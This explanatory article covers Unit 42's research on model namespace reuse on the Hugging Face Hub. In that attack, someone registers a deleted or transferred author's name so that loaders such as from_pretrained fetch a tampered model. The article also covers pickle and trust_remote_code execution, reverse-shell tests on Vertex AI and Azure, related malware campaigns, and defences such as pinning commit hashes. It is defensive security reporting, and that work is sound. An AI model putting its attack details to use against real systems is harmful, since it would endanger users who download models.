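# Unit 42's research on model namespace reuse as an AI supply-chain attack

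## How can an abandoned model name come to deliver someone else's model?

Model namespace reuse is an attack on software that downloads AI models from the internet by name. After a publisher deletes its account on a model-sharing site, an attacker registers the vacant account name and uploads a different model under the old model's name. Programs that still use the old name then download the attacker's files. This is a supply-chain attack because the attacker reaches victims through something their software depends on, without having to break into their systems.

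Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described and named the attack on 3 September 2025. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) showed that anyone could register the name of a deleted author account on the Hugging Face Hub. They used vacant names to run their own code inside Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms.

### Asking for a model by name

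The Hugging Face Hub is a public site where developers publish and download AI models. It held around 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). Each model on the Hub is a Git repository (Hugging Face, *Create and manage a repository*). Git is the version-control system most programmers use for source code. A repository is a folder together with its history, and every saved change (a commit) is identified by a long code called a hash. A model's repository usually holds the weights, which are the numbers that training produced, along with a configuration file and sometimes Python code.

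A model's name has the form Author/ModelName. The author part, or namespace, is the account name of the user or organisation that owns the repository, so a model called Translator_v1 from an organisation called AIOrg has the name AIOrg/Translator_v1. Two accounts can't hold the same name at once, but Saraf and Balassiano found that when an author deletes an account, the next person to request its name can have it.

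Developers usually download models with a line of code that passes the model's name to from_pretrained, a function in Hugging Face's Transformers library. The library builds a web address from the model's name, the name of the file it needs and the revision, or version. If the developer gave no revision, the library requests the repository's main branch, and Hugging Face's *Download files from the Hub* confirms that the default is the latest version on that branch. The Hub returns the hash of the latest commit, and the library downloads the files if it doesn't already have that version on disk.

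The timing matters here. The library looks the name up when the program runs, which may be years after the developer chose and tested the model. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* shows the library repeating the lookup at each call, even on a machine that already has a copy. And nothing in the request identifies the account that held the name on the day the developer wrote the line. Whoever holds the name today supplies the model. (Pinning, which means giving the hash of one exact commit as the revision, changes this default.)

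### Why loading a model can run code

A substituted model can give bad answers, which is already serious in a medical tool. An attacker can often do more harm, because loading a model may run code that came with it.

An attacker can hide malicious code in a model file if the file format allows it. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data-based formats, which describe a model declaratively, from code-based formats, which save the model's code objects directly. The best-known code-based format is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, which Python carries out as it reads the file. Those instructions can call any function, so a malicious file can run the attacker's code during loading, before the model is used. Such attacks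 have happened outside the laboratory. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier work on malicious pickle models that stole credentials or opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine.

Safetensors is a file format that stores only a model's weights, as plain numerical data with no instructions to execute.

The from_pretrained function loads safetensors files when a repository offers them, and Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes pickle as insecure. That preference offers limited protection against this attack, because whoever controls the name also chooses the repository's files and can leave out the safetensors version. Whether a pickle file runs hostile code depends on the loader. PyTorch, the framework most of these models use, has a restricted mode (weights_only=True) that accepts only numerical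 arrays and simple types, while its unrestricted mode runs any code the file contains.

A developer who comes across a pickle file also has no particular reason for alarm, because some popular new repositories still use the format, although most do not. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle-based models in 929 of them, or 9.3%.

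The other way in is code that the repository ships openly. Some models have an architecture that the Transformers library doesn't include, and their developers publish Python files that define it. In Siddiq and colleagues' example, DeepSeek-R1, the repository contains its own configuration script, and the user loads the model with trust_remote_code=True. The library runs the repository's code only with that setting, and the code then has the same privileges as any other program the user starts, so it can read the user's files and use their network connection.

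The trust_remote_code setting is in the developer's own program, next to the model's name, and it lets the program run code from whichever repository currently has that name. Even if the developer read every line of the original author's code before turning the setting on, the program will also run code the developer hasn't read if someone else takes over the name.

Avoiding pickle and leaving trust_remote_code off removes the two obvious risks in loading a model, but probably not all of them. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown vulnerabilities that let model files run arbitrary code in tools advertised as restoring complete models securely. Two of the resulting formal vulnerability records concern the "safe mode" of Keras, a widely used deep-learning library. The researchers conclude that no file format can guarantee safe loading by itself.

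### When the author deletes the account

Saraf and Balassiano explain the attack with a fictional organisation, DentalAI, which publishes toothfAIry, a model that finds cavities in dental images. The model is good, and developers build it into diagnostic tools and medical platforms. Suppose a hospital runs one of these tools, and each time a server starts, its software calls from_pretrained with the name DentalAI/toothfAIry, without specifying a revision. Some invented dates make the sequence easier to follow.

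In January the hospital's software requests DentalAI/toothfAIry and receives DentalAI's model. In March somebody at DentalAI deletes the organisation from the Hub, which also removes the model. The software's next request for that name returns HTTP status code 404 ("not found"), and the tool stops working. In May a stranger notices that the name is free, registers a new organisation called DentalAI and uploads a tampered model called toothfAIry. The next time a server starts, the hospital's software loads the stranger's model, and to the staff the outage seems to have fixed itself.

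In many places, a two-month outage would lead an engineer to investigate the error, find that the author had gone, and switch to another model before someone else took over the name. But the outage is a less reliable warning than the "404" error suggests.

The error is ambiguous. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.errors* defines a single "repository not found" error for both a name that doesn't exist and a private repository the user can't see. The status code also varies. According to test code for one of Hugging Face's client libraries, a missing repository should return a 404 if the user has logged in and a 401 ("unauthorised") otherwise. An engineer reading the hospital's logs in March could reasonably conclude that DentalAI had made the model private, or that the hospital's access token had expired.

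Some machines would also have no outage, because the download library keeps a local copy, or cache, of the files it has already fetched. The source code (in a release from before version 1.0) shows that the library uses its last cached copy when the Hub can't find a repository. A hospital server that already has the model in its cache would keep using DentalAI's genuine model through March and April. Only a new server, or a cloud machine that starts each time with an empty disk, would fail.

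The cache gives no protection in May, however. The Hub is now answering requests for the name again, the hash it returns doesn't match anything on the disk, and the library downloads the stranger's files. The cache may also prolong the attack. Hugging Face's *Downloading files* describes a cache with one folder per repository name, which includes a record of the latest known commit on each branch. The library overwrites that record when it sees the stranger's commit. If the Hub later took the malicious repository down, the library would fall back on the cache as it did in March, and the malicious model would keep running until someone cleared the cache.

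### When the model moves to a new owner

The other route starts with an owner's ordinary transfer of a repository from one account to another, for instance after a merger. The model's name changes accordingly. According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, a person can transfer a repository between two organisations if they have administrator rights in the old one and at least write access in the new one. Outsiders can't start a transfer, but this route doesn't require them to.

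A transfer would otherwise break every program that used the old name, so the Hub answers requests for that name with status code 307, which redirects the program to a different address. The download library follows such redirects automatically, and a comment in its source code gives renamed repositories as the reason. Users have come to rely on this. In the Hugging Face forum thread *How can I share or mirror existing model I uploaded*, Wang hesitated to move some models to an organisation's account after sharing links to them, and a reply explained that the old address would redirect automatically.

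The advice is sound as long as nobody else takes the old name. In Unit 42's second story, a larger organisation, Dentalligence, acquires DentalAI. In January the hospital's software receives DentalAI's model, as before. In March DentalAI transfers the model to Dentalligence/toothfAIry. The software still requests DentalAI/toothfAIry, but the Hub redirects the request and the hospital gets the right model. In April the administrators delete the DentalAI organisation, which now looks empty. The redirect still works after the deletion, so the hospital continues to get the right model.

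In June a stranger registers the name DentalAI and uploads a model called toothfAIry. The old address now has a real repository behind it, and the Hub serves that repository in preference to the redirect. The hospital's software asks for exactly what it asked for in January and receives the stranger's model. Dentalligence's genuine model is still there, untouched, at its new address, so nobody at Dentalligence who checks the company's own page will find anything wrong. (Account renames also leave old names behind, and a 2023 report under the name AIJacking had already described that variant.)

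Saraf and Balassiano compare the two situations as follows.

| | Author deleted | Model transferred, then old author deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | The author's account no longer exists, and the model went with it | The model has a new owner, and the old owner's account no longer exists |
| What users experience | Downtime, because the model is missing | Nothing unusual, because the Hub redirects their requests |
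| Status code | 404 | 307 |
| Warning sign | The author's page is gone | The old name leads to a different author, and the old author's page is gone |

The comparison describes the period before anyone reclaims the name. A 404 or a 307 with a missing author means a model reference is open to takeover. After a takeover, both signs disappear because the author exists again and the Hub returns the model normally, so checking only whether the name still works won't reveal the takeover.

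The transfer route is harder to notice than deletion because service never stops. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* also suggests that an attack with no downtime may draw less suspicion. When a deletion breaks a name, developers have a reason to edit the code, so deletions tend to remove some of the references an attacker could exploit. A redirect keeps the old name working and gives them no such reason, so the name can stay in a program for years after the model's author has gone.

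A hospital that recorded the commit hashes it had loaded would see the hash change in June. But the hash would also change whenever the genuine authors published an update, and software that asks for the latest version is set up to accept such changes.

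## What did Unit 42 demonstrate on Vertex AI, Azure AI Foundry and in open-source code?

The hospital in these examples is fictional, but Saraf and Balassiano tried the attack on real services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found vacant names in open-source code and on Kaggle, Google's data-science site, but report no takeovers there.

### Two cloud catalogs

Vertex AI is Google's cloud platform for building and running machine-learning models. (Since April 2026 it has been part of a larger product, Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).) Its model catalog, Model Garden, lists models from Google, other companies and open-source developers. A customer can deploy a Hugging Face model in a few steps. The model then runs in an endpoint, a cloud environment that answers requests to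 the model.

A green check mark beside a model's name means that Google has verified that the model can run on Vertex AI. Saraf and Balassiano checked whether the accounts that had published the listed Hugging Face models still existed, and found "several" verified models whose accounts no longer did. They registered one of the vacant account names, created a model with the old model's name, and put a reverse shell in it. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the endpoint connected to their server, which let them run commands on the endpoint.

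Google had verified the original author's model, but the check mark stayed with the model's name after that name began to point to different files. The mark indicated only compatibility, though a customer could easily have taken it for a sign of safety.

Saraf and Balassiano describe the environment they reached as a dedicated container with limited scope. A container runs a program with its own files and restricted access to everything else. After the test, they removed the backdoor from the model's repository. Google now scans its catalog daily for orphaned models.

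The same method worked on Microsoft's equivalent platform, Azure AI Foundry (renamed Microsoft Foundry in November 2025). The researchers found "several" models from Hugging Face whose authors' accounts no longer existed, registered one of the author names and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. Deploying the model gave them access to the endpoint, with the endpoint's Azure permissions. They call this an initial access point into the user's Azure environment. They removed this backdoor too.

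Until they did so, any other customer's deployment of either model would presumably also have connected to the researchers' server. Saraf and Balassiano don't mention any such connections or say how long the backdoors were in place.

The tests show that in 2025 two large cloud providers delivered a newcomer's model under a departed author's name. Saraf and Balassiano don't explain whether the payload was in a pickle file or a Python script, or which settings allowed it to run. A customer who deployed a hostile model from a stranger might well have had the same result, but with this attack the customer can pick a familiar model from Google's or Microsoft's own list and still get the stranger's.

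### Vacant names in open-source code

Unit 42 searched GitHub for open-source repositories that fetch models from Hugging Face, extracted the model names and checked whether each author's name had become available for anyone to register. It reports "thousands" of susceptible repositories, including well-known projects with many stars and some that belong to prominent organisations. Some of the references were to deleted models and others to transferred models, which still load normally because Hugging Face redirects the old name to the new one.

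The researchers found model references in several kinds of places, and they aren't equally dangerous. In one example, the name is written directly into the code that loads the model, so everyone who runs that code requests it. In another, the name is the default value of a command-line argument. The program requests the vacant name unless the user types a different one, and most people probably keep the default.

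Unit 42 also found vacant names in example notebooks, documentation and model cards, the pages that describe models on the Hub. Notebooks mix text with runnable code, so a reader may run the old reference by working through a tutorial. A name in documentation has no effect until somebody copies it, which may be years later.

Because of these differences, the number of repositories is a poor guide to the number of people at risk. A reference in an abandoned student project counts the same as one in a tool that hospitals run every day. The researchers also don't report how many of the references are in code that runs in normal use, and they didn't take over any of the names to find out who would request the models.

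### Kaggle and the chain of registries

A company can be exposed to the attack without dealing with Hugging Face directly. A programmer who requests a model through Google's library for Vertex AI sees a Google product and catalog. But if the catalog entry points to a repository on the Hugging Face Hub, whoever holds the author's name there controls what the programmer gets.

Kaggle offers datasets, notebooks and trained models, including thousands that originate on Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano found "several" that were vulnerable to namespace reuse and describe the risk to users as immediate. The evidence for Kaggle is weaker than for the two cloud platforms because they don't describe registering any of those names or running code through Kaggle.

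How serious the chain is depends on when a catalog fetches the files. If a catalog made its own copy before the original author left, a later takeover would have no effect until the catalog updated that copy. If it fetches from the Hub at each deployment, the takeover works immediately. The Vertex AI test shows that a deployment on that platform could deliver the new owner's files. Saraf and Balassiano don't explain which arrangement Kaggle uses.

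Intermediaries such as Kaggle and Vertex AI also make the warning signs harder to see. Their users have less reason to visit the author's page on the Hub, where they might find it gone, than engineers who download from the Hub directly.

### What is access to an endpoint worth?

An attacker who can run commands in an endpoint can probably read requests to the model and change its answers. If the hospital ran toothfAIry this way, those requests would contain patients' dental images. The attacker could also look for passwords and keys in the endpoint's settings, or use its processors for other work. Saraf and Balassiano did not demonstrate any of this, but it follows fairly directly from controlling the machine that serves the model.

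Whether the attacker can go further depends on the endpoint's permissions and how well the provider has isolated it. Unit 42 had already studied this on Vertex AI in *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024. Its researchers deployed a malicious model in their own test project. The model opened a reverse shell that ran as a service account, an identity that a program uses to call cloud services.

The account could read resources, but the researchers' attempts to create, delete and update them all failed. They could still use it to list the computing clusters that Google used for the project's deployments and obtain credentials to look inside them. They then downloaded the container images of every model deployed in the project, including models that other teams had deployed. They also found the model files in cloud storage and could copy those too.

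Those files included adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a language model. An adapter holds what the model learned from a company's own data, so it may be the model's most valuable part. Google had disabled the export button for fine-tuned language models, but the researchers got the adapters through an unrelated model's endpoint.

*ModeLeak* also describes a flaw that attackers could exploit without a malicious model. Anyone with permission to create custom training jobs could run code under a much more powerful service account. That account could read and write all the project's storage buckets and open every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Google fixed both flaws.

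So an attacker who reclaimed a name in 2025 could not simply have repeated *ModeLeak*, and Saraf and Balassiano report no new way to escape the container. *ModeLeak* shows that the isolation around an endpoint has failed before, but it lacked a convincing way to get a poisoned model to a victim. Unit 42 asked readers to imagine a data scientist unknowingly importing one from a public repository. Namespace reuse can make that happen even when the data scientist chose a reputable author.

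On Azure, how much an attacker gains depends on the permissions each customer gives the endpoint. An endpoint that can read a company's storage is much more useful to an attacker than one that can only answer requests. Saraf and Balassiano don't describe their test endpoint's permissions.

### How far the evidence goes

Saraf and Balassiano gained access to one endpoint on Vertex AI and one on Azure AI Foundry. An endpoint runs the model a customer chose, so the direct victims would be the customers who deployed the substituted model. The tests did not give the researchers control of Google's or Microsoft's platform, or of other customers' systems. In the open-source projects, they found vulnerable references but ran no code. They make a broader claim in their summary, where they write that the flaw lets attackers execute code remotely "on major platforms" and name Azure AI Foundry, Vertex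 AI and thousands of open-source projects.

Unit 42 is also vague about quantities. It reports only "several" orphaned models at Google, Microsoft and Kaggle. For GitHub repositories it says "thousands", but not how many it searched, so the share could be one in ten or one in ten thousand. Unit 42 had good reason not to publish a list of the repositories, since attackers could use it, but a total would have carried little risk and made the claim much easier to judge.

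*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) examined a related weakness in apps that developers host on Hugging Face and embed in their own websites. If a developer deletes an app whose identifier contains a hyphen, an attacker can register a conflicting name and put their own code on the website. The study recorded 5,069 app deletions in 30 days in spring 2025 and found 9 vulnerable websites. These were 5.92% of the group, which implies that the group contained about 152 websites. The study presents its findings as a lower bound. The percentage doesn't apply to models, but the deletions suggest that people routinely remove things from the Hub while others still depend on them.

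Unit 42 also has a commercial interest, since its parent company sells security assessments for cloud and AI systems and the post recommends them at the start and end. This is a reason to be careful with phrases like "fundamental flaw", but not much of a reason to doubt the two demonstrations. They come with screenshots, and Google changed how it checks its catalog after hearing about them. Press coverage adds little independent support. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* repeats the findings without reporting any further test, count or victim.

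### Have attackers used reclaimed names?

Saraf and Balassiano don't name any victims of a real attack. Attackers uploaded many malicious models to Hugging Face in 2026, but the published reports on the main campaigns don't describe anyone taking over an abandoned name. The attackers seem to have relied on new accounts and imitation.

The most successful imitation was of OpenAI. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), an account called Open-OSS published a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter in May with a nearly identical model card. A script in the repository installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The repository was listed among the site's most popular and passed 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The attackers needed only a similar name, even though OpenAI's real account was on the site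 throughout.

A campaign that began in September imitated model names more than author names. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the security firm Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The repositories posed as small test versions of Qwen2, a family of language models from Alibaba. The most popular, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, was downloaded 28,412 times and contained no model, only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. The script ran if the user had turned on trust_remote_code, and Hugging Face's automatic checks didn't catch it. Antipov doesn't explain where the account names came from, but a name like MENXIANGYU doesn't look chosen to exploit an established author's reputation.

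In November JFrog, another security company, reported an attacker using an AI agent to build and upload malicious models. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the agent used a new account to publish a fake version of Meta's Llama model. Five hours later, after someone had renamed the account, it published a fake Mistral model. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

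Three days after that report, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) described a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on the Hub. The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with a total of 2,428 downloads. All five used GGUF, a popular file format for running language models on a personal computer. One account, Mir2k, was new, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The account had created 14 repositories on a single day, 12 of them empty and named after models that people expected developers to release. This attacker was apparently preparing to exploit future demand, whereas a namespace attacker would exploit demand left over from the past.

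One of these cases does resemble the registry chain, because taking a model down from Hugging Face doesn't remove the copies that other services hold. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an identical copy of one of the malicious files, confirmed by its fingerprint, still available from Ollama, a separate service for running models locally.

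New names probably suit this kind of attacker. They are free, and when Hugging Face removed accounts in the Qwen2 campaign, 19 more repositories appeared within days. A vacant name is useful only if somebody's software still requests it, but it lets an attacker reach programs already in use without persuading anyone to download something new. That might appeal more to an attacker targeting a particular company.

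An attack like that would also be less likely to show up in these reports. Düzgün was looking for malicious instructions and hidden data in model files. That kind of search can find a malicious file under a reclaimed name, but investigators would need the account's history to tell that the name once belonged to somebody else. The lack of a reported case is therefore decent evidence that attackers haven't used reclaimed names on a large scale, but weak evidence that nobody has used one.

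## Was the weakness known before, and what have the vendors done about it?

Part of the weakness was public almost two years before Unit 42 wrote about it. In October 2023, the software-security company Legit Security described how an attacker could take over the old name of a renamed Hugging Face account. It called the attack AIJacking, a variant of RepoJacking, in which an attacker takes over the old name of a source-code repository on sites such as GitHub.

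### The AIJacking report

Renaming an account frees its old name without anyone transferring a model or deleting anything. If DentalAI had renamed its account Dentalligence, the Hub would have redirected requests for the old model names to the new ones, and the name DentalAI would have become vacant.

The redirects that hide such a change didn't always work in Python. A contributor to a 2026 thread on Hugging Face's forum, *How to change your username*, describes a case from 2022 in which a model's old name still worked in a browser and with Git, but from_pretrained failed. Developers fixed the download library's handling of redirects that August. After that, changing a model's name was less likely to cause an outage, but users also lost the main sign that they were using an old name.

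Legit Security's researchers first tried the takeover on their own account. They renamed it, confirmed that the Hub redirected requests, and found that a new user could register the old name. In a video, they hijacked a model this way and added malicious code to it.

They then looked for real accounts in the same position. Hugging Face has no public archive of past names, so they used the Wayback Machine, which keeps old copies of web pages. They collected model names from copies of Hugging Face's model list saved on several dates, requested each name from the live site and noted which ones redirected. The search found tens of accounts. The Wayback Machine hadn't saved every page, so the researchers suspected that the true number was much higher. But they seem to have counted every account whose name they confirmed had changed, so the total may include names that Hugging Face wouldn't have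 let them register.

Their main example was sberbank-ai, the former name of an account now called ai-forever, and they did take over the old name. The account's models had more than 250,000 downloads in total, but that figure doesn't measure how many programs still used the old name.

Legit Security reported the problem to Hugging Face and suggested blocking abandoned names so that nobody else can register them, which is called name retirement. Hugging Face replied that it already did this for popular names through an internal mechanism. But the mechanism had missed sberbank-ai, and Hugging Face said it had added that name to its blocklist by hand because of the report. The researchers heard nothing further, so they didn't know whether Hugging Face had improved the automatic part of the mechanism.

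### How GitHub retires names

Legit Security had pointed to GitHub as the example to follow. GitHub also redirects requests after a rename, but its redirects are just as fragile. GitHub's *Renaming a repository* warns owners not to reuse the old name for a new repository, because the redirects would stop working.

To keep strangers from doing the same thing, GitHub permanently retires some names. According to GitHub's *Username reference*, when someone renames an account, GitHub retires the old combination of owner and repository name if people cloned (copied) the repository more than 100 times in the preceding week. It also retires the names of repositories used more than 100 times that week in GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, and of any that contain an action listed on GitHub's marketplace. The same conditions apply when someone deletes an account, and GitHub's *Personal account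 reference* says that nobody else can take the username for 90 days.

For popular repositories, GitHub retires the combination of account name and repository name but leaves the account name available. If DentalAI had been a GitHub account, a stranger could have registered the name after 90 days. But if toothfAIry had been popular enough, GitHub would have stopped the stranger from creating DentalAI/toothfAIry, and the hospital's software would have kept failing safely. DentalAI's less popular repositories would not have been protected.

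This approach uses up few names, which matters on a crowded site. The user who started the Hugging Face thread complained that several names they wanted were already taken. Permanently blocking every abandoned account name would make that worse, whereas blocking only DentalAI/toothfAIry would barely restrict a legitimate new owner of the DentalAI name.

GitHub has had a version of the rule since at least April 2018, when the Donat Studios blog post *GitHub Shouldn't Allow Username Reuse* quoted it and called it "a decent half step". The blogger wanted GitHub either to retire every name under a deleted account or to give each repository a permanent address. A permanent address seems better because it would stop working when the repository disappeared, even if few people had used it, and nobody would have to choose a threshold.

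A threshold can also fail when the owner transfers the models before deleting the account. In Unit 42's second scenario, DentalAI transfers its models to Dentalligence and then deletes the empty organisation. A rule based only on the account's contents at deletion would leave the old name unprotected, even if thousands of programs still used it through the redirect. The platform would have to retire the name at the time of the transfer, or count redirected requests toward the threshold.

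However, the sberbank-ai account would very probably have met GitHub's standard. Hugging Face's model pages date from 2020, so even if the downloads had been spread evenly over four years, they would have averaged about 1,200 a week. Downloads and clones aren't quite the same measure, but 1,200 is far above 100.

### What Unit 42 added

Saraf and Balassiano write that their research "uncovered" the flaw, and they don't cite the AIJacking report. The broken redirect that their transfer scenario relies on was already public in 2023, but they extended the earlier work in two important ways.

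Legit Security had studied renamed accounts. Unit 42 found that the names of deleted accounts also become available for anyone to register, so the risk extends to models that no longer exist anywhere as well as models that have moved. Deletion is probably easier to overlook, because an owner who closes an account has little reason to think about who might use its name next.

The AIJacking report described a risk to developers whose own code contained an old name. Unit 42 also tested Vertex AI and Azure, and showed that the risk extended to customers who had picked a model from a large company's catalog and might never have typed its name.

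Legit Security counted tens of accounts that had left a name behind, while Unit 42 counted "thousands" of vulnerable GitHub repositories that used such names. The larger figure does not necessarily show an increase, because a single popular author who leaves could account for hundreds of projects.

### Does Hugging Face retire names or not?

Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42 write that "anyone can re-register a deleted namespace." Hugging Face told Legit Security in 2023 that it retired popular names. If both statements are accurate, those retired names must be exceptions to Unit 42's claim.

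Hugging Face probably blocks a limited set of names and lets people reuse the rest. This is consistent with how Unit 42 searched GitHub, where it checked both whether each model's author was gone and whether the name was available to register. It would have had little reason to make the second check if every deleted name were available.

*Your Space is My Zone* provides independent evidence that Hugging Face lets people reuse deleted names, because one of its attacks depends on it. The attacker guesses a name that a company will want, registers it, creates a private app and obtains an access token for the app, then deletes both the app and the account. If the company later registers the name and creates an app with the same title, the old token still opens it. A token lasts 24 hours, so the attacker has to repeat the cycle to keep a valid one. That works only if a deleted name becomes available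 again within a day, so Hugging Face apparently had no equivalent of GitHub's 90-day wait, at least for small accounts. The accounts in this attack are new and almost empty, so a rule for popular names wouldn't cover them.

It is harder to explain why Hugging Face's mechanism failed to protect the names of authors whose models Google and Microsoft were still offering to customers. Google had verified the models on its list, and a model in a big provider's catalog has presumably had some following, yet Unit 42 was able to register one author's name for each of its two tests. The mechanism may consider only recent downloads, and these models may have had few. It may cover renamed accounts but not deleted ones, or miss organisations that had already transferred their models elsewhere. Or it may just be unreliable, as the sberbank-ai case suggests. Unit 42 doesn't give download figures for the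 two models, and neither Unit 42 nor Hugging Face reports the mechanism's criteria, so there is little basis for choosing between these explanations.

### Google's daily scan

Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, about seven months before publishing its research. Google now scans its catalog daily for orphaned models and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which prevents customers from deploying them on Vertex AI.

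Daily scanning deals well with the situation Unit 42 found, in which Google kept offering models after their authors had left. In the hospital example, a daily scan would have marked toothfAIry within a day of the deletion in March, long before the stranger took over DentalAI's name in May.

Google's scan would probably miss a name that somebody has already reclaimed. This is an inference, because Saraf and Balassiano don't report testing the scan or describe how it identifies an orphaned model. If it checks whether the author exists, a reclaimed name would pass because it has an author again. Such a check would miss an attacker who registered a name before Google's first scan or in the hours between two scans. The token attack in *Your Space is My Zone* suggests that a few hours can be enough for an attacker.

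Much also depends on how Google removes the mark. If it stays until an employee has reviewed the model, a later takeover gains the attacker nothing on Vertex AI. If the next scan removes it automatically once the author's page is back, customers could deploy the stranger's toothfAIry in May. To prevent this, Google would have to compare the current account or files with the ones it originally verified, for example by recording the hash of the commit it tested.

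The fix is also narrow. Unit 42 doesn't describe a similar change at Kaggle, which Google owns. Scanning the catalog doesn't protect customers who run their own code on Google's servers and download models directly from the Hub.

### Microsoft and Hugging Face since the disclosure

Unit 42 also disclosed its findings to Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it describes no fix by either company. SC Media and SecurityWeek both reported that Unit 42 had notified all three vendors, and mentioned a change only at Google. Microsoft may have removed the orphaned models from its catalog without announcing it, but neither Unit 42's post nor the coverage describes a specific safeguard for Azure customers.

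Hugging Face's response matters most, because a better naming rule there would protect both the catalogs and the open-source projects. Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed. In March 2025, Hugging Face's documentation on repository settings explained who could rename or transfer a repository but didn't mention retiring the old name.

In mid-2026, it was still unclear to users what happens to old names. In *How to change your username*, a contributor who didn't work for Hugging Face searched the current documentation but couldn't find out whether Hugging Face keeps an organisation's old name as a redirect after a name change, or for how long. They guessed that "a deleted namespace retained internally" might be one reason the site rejects a requested name.

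Another user in the thread reported that an account can change its name only once, and that later attempts fail with an error. If this is a general rule, it limits how many names one account can give up, but it doesn't protect the name given up in that one change.

Owners can use GitHub's published thresholds to work out in advance whether a stranger could reuse their repository's name. Owners on Hugging Face apparently can't do this, so it is safer for them to keep an old name even when no models remain under it. *Your Space is My Zone* (June 2026) recommends that platforms follow GitHub and restrict the reuse of important names. Hugging Face has fixed several of the problems reported by the study's researchers and paid them $2,369 in rewards, but the researchers don't specify which ones were fixed.

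Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), announced on 3 September in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that the chip maker had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. He wrote that more than 200,000 companies use the platform and that Nvidia could help improve its reliability and safety, but he made no commitment about account names.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face isn't complete. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) gave the first half of 2027 as the expected date, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that this hadn't changed. The US Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). Because the inquiry is about competition,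 it seems unlikely to produce a rule on abandoned names.

### Other names that led to the wrong files

Since Unit 42's post, researchers have described other ways that software can get a stranger's files when it relies on a name. Retiring the names of deleted accounts wouldn't have prevented any of the following three.

The from_pretrained function accepts either a model's name on the Hub or the path of a local folder, and the two can look identical. *AI Model Confusion*, by the security company Checkmarx, showed that if code refers to a local folder such as checkpoints/some-model and the folder is missing, the library looks for a model of that name on the Hub, where an attacker may have registered an account called "checkpoints". Checkmarx demonstrated the attack with sample code from a Fortune 500 company and reported it to Hugging Face on 22 October 2025. Hugging Face's security team suggested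 further precautions. Unlike in namespace reuse, no trusted author ever held the attacker's account name, and the developer never meant to use the Hub.

The vulnerable websites that *Your Space is My Zone* found had embedded Spaces, which are apps hosted by Hugging Face. Different app names can produce the same web address because Hugging Face replaces the slash in the name with a hyphen, so user/app-name and user-app/name both become user-app-name. Once the owner of one app deletes it, whoever holds the other account name can claim the address. The attacker doesn't need the victim's account name, so the attack works even if the victim still has the account.

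Google's programming library for Vertex AI had a related flaw in early 2026, which Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* described on 16 June. The library built the name of a customer's default storage bucket (an online folder) from the project's ID and region. If a bucket with that name already existed, the library uploaded the customer's model there without checking who owned it. An attacker therefore had to create a bucket with that name before anyone else did, then replace the uploaded model in the roughly 2.5 seconds before Vertex AI read it. Google added a random component to the bucket names on 31 March and an ownership check in version 1.148.0 on 15 April, 41 days after Unit 42 reported the flaw.

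## Which of the recommended defences stop the attack, and where do they fall short?

Hugging Face apparently still lets strangers register at least some deleted names, so people who download models have to protect themselves. Saraf and Balassiano recommend three measures: pin each model to an exact version, copy important models to trusted storage, and search code for names that somebody could reclaim. Pinning and copying keep a stranger's model from loading, whether the original author deleted or transferred the model. Searching doesn't stop the attack by itself, but it shows developers which lines to fix.

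### Pinning a version

Pinning takes one extra argument in the line that loads the model. Here is the change for the hospital's software, with Unit 42's placeholder where the real hash would go:

```
from_pretrained("DentalAI/toothfAIry")
from_pretrained("DentalAI/toothfAIry", revision="abcdef1234567890")
```

Git calculates a commit's full 40-character hash from its files, date, message and the commits before it, so changing any file produces a different hash. If a stranger registers DentalAI and uploads a tampered toothfAIry, its commits will have new hashes. When the hospital's software requests the old hash, the Hub won't find it and the download will fail. The stranger could also upload a copy of DentalAI's original commits, but then a request for the old hash would return the genuine files.

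A branch name or tag gives no such protection. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the revision can be a branch, a tag or a commit. The stranger's repository will have a main branch too, and the stranger can attach a tag such as v1.0.0 to any files they like. The library converts the branch name to a commit hash early in each load, but this doesn't help against the stranger because the library looks the branch up again at the next load. A user who had read the code suggested in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* that the conversion prevents an update from mixing files from two versions.

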